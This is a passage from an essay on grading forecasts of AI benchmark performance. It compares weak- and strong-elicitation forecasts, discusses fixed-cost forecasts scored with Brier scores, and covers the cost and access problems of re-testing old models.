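For the weak-elicitation forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in one simple agent with a command line, Python and a file editor. Each attempt stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The strong-elicitation forecasts also used the best scores from public leaderboards, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost twice as high on SWE-bench Verified as it did in the simple agent. For RE-Bench they had only METR's scores, obtained with little elicitation, so they made only one forecast.

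| Benchmark | Weak elicitation, January 2026 | Strong elicitation, January 2026 | Best result counted at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (expert = 1) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.13, on five of seven tasks |

The strong forecast was 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. The Cybench result has a small flaw, because Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those 39, so its score is 80% if the missing task counts as a failure.

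The largest miss was on RE-Bench, where Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the expert around December 2026 and at least one did so a year earlier. Their 95% interval, August 2025 to May 2033, included the actual date, but a range of nearly eight years is of limited use for planning.

They had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored the new reasoning models, which use much more computation per answer. The AI Digest survey, which many people answered after OpenAI announced o3, came far closer on RE-Bench, with a median forecast of 1.1, but did no better on the other two benchmarks.

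The gap between the two forecasts is perhaps the most useful part of the paper. For SWE-bench Verified, strong elicitation moves the forecast date for agents reaching 90% from January 2028 to March 2026, 22 months earlier. For Cybench, it moves the date only six months, from June 2027 to December 2026. Pimpale and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to how little effort people had put into eliciting Cybench performance. Their strong-elicitation forecast for it therefore reflected fairly weak elicitation and came out too low. A high-elicitation line drawn from public leaderboards depends on how hard people have tried so far, which differs greatly between benchmarks.

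The weak forecasts have not yet been scored. The best published scores can't resolve them, because those scores come from whatever set-up worked best. Someone would have to run the leading models of late 2025 in the same simple agent with the same limits. This experiment is easy, and Pimpale and colleagues published their code, but a conditional forecast is a poor test of the forecaster unless somebody plans to create the condition.

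### Forecasts at a fixed cost

A forecaster can state a budget instead of a set-up, since anyone can check whether a result cost less than $10 per task, but people can disagree about what counts as "strong elicitation". In a footnote to her Planned Obsolescence forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026, such as organising a child's birthday party, Cotra acknowledges that a precise prediction would need a maximum inference budget. Where the budget matters, she assumes it is about what a person would charge for the task. She expects it to matter rarely, because an AI usually either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it very cheaply.

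The results on token budgets support half of this. The budget mattered a great deal in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, where the larger token limit lifted the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. But an attempt at the larger limit cost only about $10 on average, far less than an expert's wages for 14 hours. Most current tests likewise spend well below what human labor would cost. A forecast at human cost therefore assumes more elicitation than testers seldom pay for, and grading it with ordinary benchmark scores will tend to make it look too high.

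The forecaster can give a separate probability for each of several budgets, so that a late result at one budget does not affect the forecasts for lower ones. Microsoft's work on MMLU gives GPT-4's score at several budgets, which allows a worked example with invented forecasts.

| Budget per question | GPT-4's best score in Microsoft's comparison | 90% reached? | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
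| 1 call | 86.4% | No | 5% | 0.003 |
| 20 calls | 89.56% | No | 15% | 0.023 |
| 100 calls | 90.1%, with about 31 calls | Yes | 30% | 0.49 |

The forecasts must not fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows everything a smaller one does. The table shows how much the forecaster thinks elicitation helps, and the grades show where she was wrong. Here she was right about small budgets and too sceptical about large ones. Each "no" could still change, since a better prompt might reach 90% with one call, so each row still needs a deadline or a time window.

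### Re-testing old models

Rules B and C work only if people test old models again. The computation is affordable for a single question-and-answer benchmark. Microsoft's method makes about 31 calls for each of MMLU's roughly 15,000 questions, which would cost about $9,000 at an assumed price of two cents per call. Agent tests cost more. ARC Prize spent $18,817 to run GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with its better harness. Skilled labour probably costs more than either, since a re-test adds information only if somebody tries methods that the original testers didn't have.

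Re-testing the model behind every old question would be too expensive for a forecasting site with hundreds of them, and relying on volunteers would bring back the bias towards famous models. A cheaper option is an audit. The site could resolve every question by the deadline rule, then pick 20 of 200 "no" resolutions at random and pay a team to re-test those models with the methods available a year later. If six of the 20 change to "yes", an estimated 30% of the "no" resolutions understated the model, with a standard error of about 10 points. The individual grades would stand, but the estimate could be used as a correction when judging whether forecasters underestimated what models could do, as opposed to what would be published.

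Retesting an old model also requires access to it. Anyone with a copy of an open model's weights can test it for as long as suitable hardware is around. If a developer offers a model only through its own service, outsiders can no longer run the original once the developer updates or withdraws it. Under rule B, a no about such a model becomes permanent at that point, regardless of what the model could do. Answers about open models keep changing from no to yes, so over the years forecasters will seem to have underestimated open models more than closed ones.

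A window of six months or a year avoids most of this, if it ends while the model is still available. If testers also store 64 answers per question at release, someone can later apply a new voting method or a better verifier without access to the model. Stored answers can't show how the model would have performed with a new prompt or harness, and for agents those have recently been the larger source of gains. Testing them would require the developer to keep the old weights and let outside testers use them.
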